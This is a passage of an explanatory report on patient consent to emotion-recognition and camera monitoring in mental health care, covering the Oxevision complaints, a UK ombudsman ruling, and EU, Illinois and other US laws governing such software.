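A patient can make some of these decisions while well. For example, they could agree that if they become acutely ill, staff may use voice analysis for up to 72 hours, alarms will go only to the nurse in charge, and staff will not call the police because of an alarm alone. Ethicists sometimes call such an agreement a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens.

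Consent is difficult to judge when a patient agreed to emotion recognition in March but objects in June. If the patient still has capacity, the June decision should prevail, because otherwise they could never withdraw consent. If they have lost capacity, the March agreement is good evidence of what they wanted, but staff also have to consider how much distress it would cause to use the system despite the patient's objection.

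Advance consent should lapse when the system changes. A patient who agreed to voice scoring has not agreed to a camera the clinic adds later or to an update that starts estimating suicide risk.

### Can safety justify monitoring without consent?

The argument for monitoring without consent is strongest when a patient is alone, is too unwell to decide and could die within minutes. A remote pulse check may also be less intrusive than several staff entering the room. The patients in most danger may be the most likely to refuse, so a system that depends on consent could miss them.

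LIO, the maker of Oxevision, offers a version of this argument. In *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts*, Williamson (2026) reports the company's claims that unmonitored bedrooms create severe risks and that its system flagged 935 ligature incidents and 436 self-harm events on Essex wards. Those numbers would strongly support the argument if staff would otherwise have missed most of the incidents, but a count of alerts can't show that.

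One objection to monitoring is that it can itself cause distress and lead patients to hide. Wilkinson reports that some patients were so frightened of being watched that they slept in the bathroom or the corridor. A patient who goes into the bathroom to avoid the camera is out of its view and may be in more danger there.

An emotion alarm could lose its benefit if it leads patients to hide their distress. In the earlier invented example, following up every alarm raised the number of crises caught from 12 to about 18. If monitoring led a third of patients in crisis to hide it successfully from both therapist and software, the number caught would fall back to 12. Emotion recognition is particularly vulnerable to this because patients can force a smile or sound cheerful far more easily than they can change their pulse.

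Safety could in principle justify some monitoring without consent, but only if the benefit outweighs the distress and concealment. No trial has shown such a benefit for emotion recognition, so there is currently no good case for using it on a patient who has refused.

### Oxevision and the case of Miss B

Oxevision, which monitors patients live but doesn't estimate their emotions, shows how consent to such monitoring has worked in practice. A patient known as Miss B was admitted to a ward run by Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust (EPUT) in October 2021. Woodward reports in *NHS trust criticised for remote patient monitoring* that staff would come in while she was showering, tell her how long she had been there and ask her to hurry because of the alerts. Miss B said that nobody had asked for her consent, that staff contradicted one another about whether the system recorded her,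 and that they refused to turn it off.

In spring 2026, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the NHS in England, partly upheld her complaint. As Williamson reports, it found four failings:

- The trust had not sought her consent.
- It had not given her enough information about the system.
- It had not turned the camera off when she asked.
- It had not kept adequate records of how staff used the system in her care.

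The ombudsman concluded that the monitoring had worsened her anxiety, and told the trust to pay her £925. The trust apologized.

The ruling matters for emotion recognition because it treats poor consent as a cause of harm. The ombudsman's chief executive, quoted by Woodward, said the lack of transparency increased Miss B's anxiety and undermined her trust when she was already distressed. A distress monitor introduced in the same way could also increase a patient's distress. The ruling doesn't decide whether bedroom cameras are lawful or useful.

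Her experience seems to reflect the trust's wider practice rather than a single nurse's mistake. Novara Media's *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech* (2026) reports that the trust told the Lampard Inquiry that staff had relied on patients' "implicit consent". Under an earlier policy, which EPUT described in reply to a freedom of information request, the clinical team decided whether to disable the system in a patient's room. If they did, staff had to update the care plan and file a Datix, the form NHS staff use to report incidents. Acting on a patient's refusal therefore meant extra work for staff and was recorded in the same way as an incident.

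Another patient, Eliza, told staff when she was detained that she did not consent. According to Hunt in *A private spy on the ward*, staff replied that she couldn't opt out and that her consent wasn't required.

A camera may become part of some patients' paranoia. Sophie Alderman, who was 27, killed herself in an Essex hospital in August 2022 while the Oxevision camera system was monitoring her. Her mother told Hits Radio that Alderman's illness had made her afraid of being spied on, and that there was no clear record that she had understood the camera or consented to it, or that anyone had considered how it would affect her. One case can't establish how often cameras worsen paranoia, but it shows why a clinic should ask about a patient's fears before switching one on.

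After the ruling, the Essex trust considered pausing the system but decided to continue with new controls. Stop Oxevision, a campaign group run by people with experience of psychiatric wards, reports in *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026) that the camera now stays off until the patient gives informed consent. A 2025 review had already offered only "limited assurance" about how the trust obtained consent.

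### One camera, several consent rules

NHS England published its principles in February 2025, more than three years after Miss B's admission. They rule out a "blanket approach", in which staff use a technology on every patient on a ward, and forbid hospitals to use technology in place of staff time with patients. But the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026) shows that NHS trusts have had very different rules for the same camera.

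| Trust | Where staff use the camera | Consent | If the patient objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Health | 25 of 26 mental health wards | Off until the patient agrees | Staff can override the patient only if they lack capacity and the camera is in their best interests |
| North East London, first policy | Seclusion rooms | Not required, but staff inform patients and families | The team follows the patient's wishes "if clinically safe to do so" |
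| North East London, now | Seclusion rooms and places of safety | On by default | No opt-out described |
| East London | Seclusion areas on 13 wards | No standard process | The team discusses it, and the patient can't opt out without its agreement |
| South London and Maudsley, 2019–2022 | One seclusion room and a unit for a single patient | Not sought | Patients in the seclusion room could raise objections |

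Seclusion means isolating a patient in a locked room, and a place of safety is where police can take someone who needs an urgent mental health assessment. The table's Oxford row describes ordinary bedrooms. In seclusion, Oxford staff can proceed without consent if the patient lacks capacity, the clinical team agrees, and the patient either is refusing physical checks or poses a significant risk to others.

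East London says it does not always ask for consent because patients in seclusion are often too distressed for a meaningful discussion, and asking could delay checks or make the distress worse. This is a reasonable argument for the first hour, but it is weaker once the patient has calmed down, when NHS England's principles require staff to ask.

The North East London trust changed its policy so that the camera was off by default in ordinary bedrooms, and staff needed the patient's agreement to turn it on. Yet a review in July 2025 found little evidence that patients' consent was fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion. The review recommended removing the cameras from bedrooms and gradually from seclusion areas too, but a later paper recommended keeping them in seclusion to monitor vital signs. The trust therefore kept the cameras only in seclusion, where patients were least able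 to consent. Keeping them there could be defensible for checking a sedated patient's breathing, but the same reasoning would not extend to estimating how the patient feels.

### What the two sides want

Campaigners disagree that better consent forms would solve the problem. Rachel Harger, a lawyer for Stop Oxevision, told Williamson that "consent is not a cure-all", because patients can only give meaningful consent to something that is clinically justified. *The Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech*, by NSUN, a mental health network run by service users, calls for all settings to stop using the system immediately. Harger's point applies more strongly to emotion recognition, since a patient's consent doesn't make an inaccurate score useful.

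The company's head of patient safety, Laura Cozens, accepted at the inquiry that the system may not suit everyone. Asked whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, she answered "Possibly, yes", according to Hits Radio. The Royal College of Psychiatrists sees a possible role for digital monitoring, but wants independent research, safeguards on consent and no blanket use.

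Part of the argument is about what counts as surveillance. The CQC's *Vision based monitoring systems* says providers should not use these cameras for surveillance, which the regulator defines as continual monitoring to protect people from abuse, neglect or crime. By that definition, filming a patient all night for health reasons isn't surveillance, though the patient may not see much difference.

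In December 2025, Stop Oxevision's lawyers asked the inquiry to recommend that the Essex trust stop using the cameras in bedrooms within three months. The inquiry's chair, Baroness Kate Lampard, said in October 2026 that she would make interim recommendations if she found issues that might pose an urgent risk to patients, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks*. Her final recommendations are not due until 2028. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, is separately investigating the company behind the system.

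### What patients say

Patients' attitudes depend on what the technology does and whom researchers ask. *Patients Warn That Mental Health Surveillance Could Undermine Care* (Sears, 2026) reports research in which patients and nurses feared that video monitoring would damage trust, privacy and dignity and replace human care. At Oxford Health, by contrast, feedback on Oxevision from patients and staff was generally positive, although the organisation's evaluation was limited in scope.

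Refusals may be more informative than opinions, and a substantial number of patients apparently do refuse when they have a real chance to. In the study of feedback to therapists, few clients agreed to automated analysis. In the before-and-after study of Oxevision, a quarter to a third of patients had not consented to the camera.

Studies that question only people who agreed to take part, such as the one on home-care patients in New York, miss these refusals. A clinic that wants to know what its patients think should also ask those who refused, and should ask about emotion inference separately from the use of a camera.

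### A recorded notice on a helpline

Many phone services play a message saying that they may record calls for training and quality. A crisis line that relied on such a message to analyze callers' emotions would have given notice but not obtained consent.

The message doesn't mention that software will infer the caller's emotions or suicide risk. The caller may be too distressed to take it in, and nobody checks whether they understood. The only way to refuse is to hang up, which could mean losing the help they need that night. An anonymous caller also can't easily withdraw consent later, because the helpline may have no way to find their recording.

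A fuller message could also do harm. In 10,000 calls to a hotline like the one in Hangzhou, about 150 callers would be at high risk. If a message about emotion analysis made 2% of callers hang up, and high-risk callers hung up at the same rate as others, about three high-risk callers would lose the chance to talk to a counsellor. The software would have to help at least that many others to offset this. A helpline could measure this effect by comparing hang-up rates for different versions of the message.

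For research, counsellors could ask at the end of a call whether the helpline may keep the recording and analyze it. This gives callers a real choice after they have received help. But it would leave out people who hang up abruptly or whose calls end with an ambulance, so researchers would have to report how many calls were missing and how serious they were. For live analysis, a helpline may have no way to get real consent from a first-time caller in crisis. A helpline that wanted to use it anyway would need strong evidence of benefit, should store as little data as possible, and should not describe the recorded message as consent.

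### What an adequate consent process would contain

In ordinary therapy, the conversation should take place before the first monitored session, with someone other than the therapist. For the system in the invented example, the explanation could be as short as this:

> Software can estimate from your face and voice how distressed you are. Your therapist would see the estimate during the session. The estimate is often wrong. Over 12 sessions, about 7 in 10 people who are never in danger would have at least one false alarm. We don't know how well it works for people who take your medication. If there is an alarm, your therapist will ask how you are. The software can't call the police or send you to hospital. You can say no now or stop at any time, and you will get the same treatment.

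The patient would then answer three questions separately: whether the therapist may see live estimates of their emotions, whether the clinic may store them, and whether the developer may use the recordings for training. The answer to each should be "no" until the patient says otherwise. The clinic should also ask whether being watched or recorded frightens the patient, and what they would want to happen if they became too unwell to decide.

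NHS England's principles give a good list of what to write in the care plan, including the name of the technology, the reason for using it, when and how staff will use it, what they told the patient, how they reached the decision, what will happen to the data, when they will review it, and how the patient can withdraw. The patient gets a copy. For emotion recognition, the plan should also state which emotions or risks the software estimates, and what it must not estimate without a new agreement.

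During sessions, the patient should be able to see that the system is on and switch it off without explaining why. Afterwards, they should be able to see any stored score and add their own account of how they felt. Staff should ask for consent again after a software update, a change in the patient's capacity or a false alarm, which gives the patient a better understanding of what they agreed to.

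A week after patients agree, someone outside the treatment team could test the consent process by asking a sample of them what the software estimates, who sees the result and how to switch the software off. If many can't answer, the clinic needs to rewrite its explanation. If almost nobody refuses or switches the software off, the clinic should find out whether patients believe they can.

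## What the law allows in the European Union and the United States

In the European Union, a clinic may use software to estimate a patient's emotions from the face or voice under certain conditions. Illinois prohibits licensed therapists from doing this, even if the patient agrees. The rest of the United States has no single rule, so privacy law, device law and a few state statutes each cover part of the question. England, where the ombudsman ruled on Oxevision, is outside both systems.

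### What counts as emotion recognition in the EU

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and legislators amended it in July 2026. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces part of the amended text, which defines biometric data as personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Such data can come from a face, a voice or a pulse but not from a transcript, so software that analyses only words falls outside the definition of an emotion recognition system.

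This boundary has little to do with accuracy. In the hotline studies, software that worked from transcripts judged risk better than software that worked from sound, but the emotion recognition rules apply only to the software that worked from sound. They also apply to a system that adds a note such as "sounds anxious" to the transcript, because it infers that emotion from the caller's voice.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret "emotions" broadly, so a developer can't avoid the rules by saying that its system detects an angry "attitude" instead. Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions. Detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile or a raised voice, doesn't count as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A display that shows "brows lowered" might therefore be exempt,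 but not if it turns lowered brows into a distress score.

The table applies these definitions to the kinds of software in earlier sections. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the doubtful cases.

| Software | Emotion recognition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distress score from face or voice | Yes | It infers an emotion from biometric data |
| Suicide-risk score from a caller's voice | Probably | Planning suicide is an intention |
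| Suicide-risk score from a transcript | No | It uses no biometric data |
| Microphone alarm for aggression | Probably | It infers anger from the voice |
| Camera that measures pulse and position | No | It doesn't infer an emotion |
| Depression test from the voice | Unclear | Depression is an illness that involves emotion |

It is unclear how the depression test would be classified, because under the Commission's draft, identifying whether someone is sick isn't emotion recognition. But the draft treats software that sorts patients by stage of disease from the way they walk as high-risk "biometric categorisation", since it infers their health. A voice test for depression could fall into the same class. This would make little difference to a developer, because both classes carry high-risk duties and a duty to tell patients.

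### High-risk duties and when they start

The act classifies every emotion recognition system it doesn't ban as "high-risk". Developers have to manage risks, use suitable training and test data, and state each system's accuracy in its instructions, including its accuracy for particular groups where appropriate. Clinics have to follow those instructions, keep logs and assign competent staff to oversee the system. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that human involvement doesn't remove high-risk status, so a clinic can't avoid these duties by leaving the final decision to the therapist.

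These rules would give clinics some of the figures that developers now often leave out. But the act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no minimum, so a developer could meet the duty to report accuracy by publishing a poor result.

Most of the duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the act, postponed them.

| Date | What applies |
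|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people that emotion recognition is operating |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for emotion recognition systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

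One reason for the delay was that Europe's standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards developers are supposed to follow. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of these standards had appeared by the time of the update, and it covers how a company manages quality. There is still no agreed standard for testing the accuracy of an emotion recognition system.

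The amended act also exempts systems put on the market before the high-risk duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A private clinic that bought a system in November 2027 might therefore use it for years without those duties applying, but a public hospital would have to comply by August 2030.

Some systems will belong to both high-risk classes because they recognize emotions and are also medical devices. Their developers follow the approval procedure for medical devices. The amended act gives no separate starting date for these systems, so developers would be wise to prepare for December 2027.

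### Telling people that the software is running

The clinic, rather than the developer, must clearly tell people exposed to an emotion recognition system that it is operating, no later than their first exposure. The July 2026 amendments did not change this duty. The European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 50*, shows only one amended paragraph, which concerns codes of practice for AI-generated content.

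Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the clinic has to inform everyone exposed to the system, including children. A patient's partner who joins a video session needs to be told too. The clinic can inform people in writing, aloud or with an icon, and must accommodate people with disabilities.

The duty also covers recordings analysed later. A clinic that wanted to run a new distress model on stored therapy videos, originally made for training staff, would first have to contact the patients. A helpline usually couldn't contact anonymous callers, which is a strong reason to give notice before recording the call or not to analyse the recordings.

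A brief notice such as "Software is estimating your emotions during this call" would probably satisfy the AI Act. The Act doesn't require the clinic to explain why it uses the software, but data protection law does. The usual message about recording calls for training and quality would not be enough.

The Commission also says that giving notice doesn't make the use lawful. The duty to give notice is weaker than a consent requirement because it gives patients no right to refuse. It also doesn't require the clinic to disclose how often the software is wrong.

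A clinic shouldn't assume that an older system is exempt from the duty to give notice. Read literally, the amended act exempts operators of unchanged older high-risk systems from everything except the bans, and that exemption could cover the notice duty. But the Commission treats the duty as having applied since 2 August 2026, and patients have a separate right to information under data protection law.

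### The therapist is at work

The EU AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A therapist in a session is at work, so software that can lawfully be used to infer the patient's emotions can be unlawful to use on the therapist.

A clinic that offers therapy by video might want a live distress score for the patient, and the developer might suggest also scoring the therapist's warmth.

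Scoring a patient's emotions is allowed under conditions because the patient isn't the worker, even though the session takes place in a workplace. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat a similar case, software that detects anger in the voices of a call centre's customers, as high-risk rather than banned. The clinic would have to tell the patient that the system is in use, comply with data protection law and meet the high-risk duties once they apply.

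The therapist's score is probably banned. Warmth is close enough to an emotion that a regulator could easily treat it as one, and a manager could use the score to judge the therapist's performance. The therapist's agreement wouldn't make the score legal, because the ban has no exception for consent. Calling the therapist a contractor probably wouldn't either. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission wants "worker" in the high-risk rules to cover more than people with formal employment contracts, and the workplace ban is likely to get a similarly broad reading.

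A clinic that relied on the medical exception to score its therapists would be taking a serious risk. In its 2025 guidelines on banned practices, the Commission interprets the exception narrowly and excludes general monitoring of stress or burnout at work. Fines for banned uses can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The clinic could still argue that it scores therapists for a medical reason, since a warmer therapist may help the patient recover and the exception doesn't specify whose health the reason must concern.

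If the software confuses their voices, it can score the therapist even when the clinic wants to score only the patient. An occasional error is different from a system designed to monitor staff, but the clinic should still prevent such errors where it can. On a video call, it can send the software only the patient's sound and picture. In a shared room, it can give the patient a separate microphone and delete any segment that the software can't confidently assign to the patient.

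Therapists can still use a display of how much they talk or where they look, like the one clinicians tried in video consultations, because it doesn't infer emotion. Employment and privacy law also apply.

The ban causes similar difficulties elsewhere in health care:

- A hospital that used a voice app to check its own nurses for sadness or fear, as in the Taiwanese study, would be inferring workers' emotions. If the purpose was general wellbeing, the medical exception probably wouldn't apply.
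- A microphone that listens for aggression on a ward also picks up the nurses. The hospital could rely on the safety exception if it used the alarms only to protect people, but not if a manager used them to find out which nurses sounded irritable.
- A counselling service at a university treats patients inside an educational institution. It would need the medical exception even to analyse the patient's face, and its case would be stronger if the software were an approved medical device.

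### Health data and biometric data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all of these systems, including those that analyse only transcripts. According to the Commission's draft, the GDPR gives extra protection to certain kinds of data, including health data and biometric data used "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person".

Mayer Brown explains that the AI Act defines "biometric data" more broadly than the GDPR does, because it doesn't require the data to identify anyone. A distress model that measures a patient's voice without checking whose voice it is may use biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. This makes little practical difference in a clinic, because a patient's distress score is health information, which the GDPR gives extra protection anyway.

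A clinic may use health data only if one of the GDPR's exceptions applies. One exception is explicit consent, and another covers care by a professional who has a duty of confidentiality. A clinic may therefore sometimes have a lawful basis under the GDPR for the analysis without asking for consent. There are still ethical reasons to ask, and national medical law may require it. The exception for care doesn't cover a developer who wants to train a new product on the recordings, since that isn't part of the patient's care.

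Under the GDPR, patients can ask for a copy of their scores and challenge inaccurate data. The regulation also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person. A system that automatically sent the police whenever a score passed a set threshold would be very hard to justify under that rule, while a private prompt to a therapist would raise far fewer problems.

The July 2026 amendments make it easier to test whether a system works equally well for different groups. To compare error rates by ethnicity, a clinic or developer has to record patients' ethnicity, which is specially protected data. The amended AI Act allows this when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. The organisation must restrict access to the data, must not pass it on, and must delete it once the bias has been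 corrected. The amendment permits clinics to run such tests but does not require them to.

### When software becomes a medical device

In the EU, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating a disease. This depends on the manufacturer's claims, so the same app is probably a device if the company advertises it as a way to monitor depression between appointments, but probably not if the company says only that it "helps you notice your mood".

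The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes by risk. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A suicide alarm could therefore belong in a high class, because a therapist who relied on it might miss a patient in danger if it failed to go off.

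Medical device law requires clinical evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended. This matters more for patients than anything the AI Act currently requires, because a manufacturer has to support its medical claims. But a company can avoid the requirement by making weaker claims. A clinic that uses a "wellness" product to judge suicide risk would then rely on software that nobody has assessed for that purpose.

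The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that researchers develop and use only for research, so most of the offline studies in earlier sections would have been outside it. But the amended act requires a testing plan for trials of a future commercial product on real patients, and participants generally have to give informed consent. A silent trial on live sessions would probably need both if its aim was to bring a product to market.

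### The Illinois ban

Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. The Act prohibits licensed professionals from allowing AI to "detect emotions or mental states". They also may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or produce treatment plans they haven't reviewed and approved.

The ban is broader than anything in the EU's rules because it isn't limited to biometric data, so it also covers a model that detects hopelessness from a transcript rather than a voice. The act makes no exception for patient consent or for devices that federal regulators have authorized. However, its definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so the ban doesn't seem to apply directly to psychiatrists.

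Therapists may still use AI for administrative work and for what the act calls supplementary support, such as preparing notes. If they record or transcribe the session for that support, they must first tell the patient in writing that they will use AI and for what specific purpose, and the patient must agree. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. The notice required by the EU's AI Act can leave out the purpose.

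Permitted support may be hard to distinguish from banned detection. A program that writes "client reported feeling hopeless" records the patient's words, but one that writes "client appeared depressed" infers a mental state. A therapist who uses AI to write notes would need to turn off comments of the second kind. Deleting them afterwards might not be enough, because the software would already have made the inference.

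The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. If it treated each session as a separate violation, a 12-session course of therapy with a live distress display could lead to fines of up to $120,000.

The act exempts peer support, religious counselling, and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. These exemptions protect volunteers and clergy from a law meant for professional therapy. But a volunteer on a peer support line might then be allowed to use a voice-emotion display that a trained psychologist may not, although the volunteer would probably be less able to recognize a wrong score.

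### Other state laws

Nevada passed a law in 2025 that bars mental health professionals from using AI in care they provide directly to patients, but allows administrative uses. The law doesn't mention emotion recognition, but it would probably prohibit a tool that shows a therapist live estimates of a patient's distress. Utah's 2025 law is narrower. It requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what their suppliers may do with users' data, but largely doesn't regulate the tools therapists themselves use.

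Since November 2025, New York has required companies that offer AI companions to have a procedure for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts and referring them to crisis services. An AI companion in New York must therefore look for signs that a therapist in Illinois may not let software look for. The laws conflict less than this suggests, because a therapist can ask the patient directly, whereas someone using an AI companion may not be talking to anyone else.

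Illinois also has the best-known biometric privacy law in the country. Its 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to give written notice and get a written release before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of facial geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. But the law excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting, so it gives therapy patients little protection from emotion recognition.

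The therapist's position is again less clear than the patient's. In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court decided a case about nurses who had to scan their fingerprints to open medicine cabinets. It held that the health care exclusion can cover workers' data too, if the hospital collects it for treatment, payment or operations. A clinic might use that ruling to defend scanning a therapist's face, but it would have to show that the scan served one of those purposes.

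Washington's My Health My Data Act covers much of what federal health privacy law leaves out. Its definition of health data includes biometric data and inferences about health that software draws from other information. A company selling a mood app in Washington could therefore need a user's consent before estimating distress from their voice.

### Federal health privacy and device rules

The main federal health privacy law in the United States, HIPAA, applies to most clinics and to companies that handle patient data for them. It generally lets a clinic use a patient's information for treatment without written permission, so it wouldn't stop a therapist from seeing a distress score. But a developer who wants to train its own product on the recordings usually needs the patient's permission or data with the identifying details removed. Those details include voiceprints and full-face images,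 and removing them leaves little for an emotion model to learn from.

HIPAA applies to health care providers that handle certain transactions electronically, such as insurance claims, so a free crisis line or a consumer app may fall outside it. The Federal Trade Commission can still act if such a service misleads its users. In 2023, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the agency accused it of sharing users' health information with advertisers despite promising to keep it private.

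The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. As in the EU, how a product is regulated depends heavily on what its manufacturer claims it does. The FDA generally doesn't enforce device rules against low-risk products that make only general wellness claims, such as helping people manage stress, but an app that claims to detect depression can't rely on that policy.

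Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, but emotion recognition from a camera or microphone probably doesn't qualify. The exemption excludes software that analyses "a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system". Clinicians must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation themselves, which is difficult when a neural network represents a voice as numbers with no stated meaning. Software that analyses only a transcript might have a better chance if it showed the therapist which sentences it relied on.

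The FDA had not authorized any mental health devices based on generative AI when one of its advisory committees met to discuss them in November 2025. Audio language models that rate distress would raise many of the same questions, including how to test a system whose answers change with the wording of the prompt.

### Ban it or regulate it?

Supporters of a ban can cite the "serious concerns" about the scientific basis of emotion recognition in the Commission's draft guidelines, which list limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability among its shortcomings. Given these concerns, it is odd that a clinic may use the technology on a patient in distress but an employer may not use it on an office worker. The medical exception assumes a medical benefit that no trial has yet shown.

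A ban is also easier to follow and enforce. A therapist in Illinois doesn't have to judge whether a developer tested its system on enough patients taking antipsychotics, and patients don't have to refuse a request from the person they depend on for treatment. Under the EU's approach, patients receive a notice, which does little to help them if the emotion score is wrong and the therapist believes it.

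The case for regulating use rather than banning it is strongest when a ban covers very different tools. The Illinois act treats a facial score that can barely distinguish a negative expression from a neutral one the same as a transcript model that finds 79% of high-risk callers. It also makes no exception for research. A licensed therapist in Illinois could violate it by taking part in a silent trial, even though nobody would see the scores and the trial could show whether the ban was justified. If a tool proved useful, patients there would have to wait for the legislature to change the law.

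Until December 2027, the EU's AI Act requires a clinic that analyses only its patients to do little more than notify them. After that, the developer will have to report the system's accuracy but won't have to show that using it helps anyone. Medical device law comes closer to requiring proof of benefit, so the EU could close much of this gap by treating any emotion score that clinicians use in treatment as a medical device, whatever the manufacturer calls it.

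The evidence so far supports a ban on routine use with an exception for research. Illinois could add an exception for trials that an ethics board has approved and patients have agreed to join. Therapists would lose little by waiting for the results, since they can still ask patients about their feelings.
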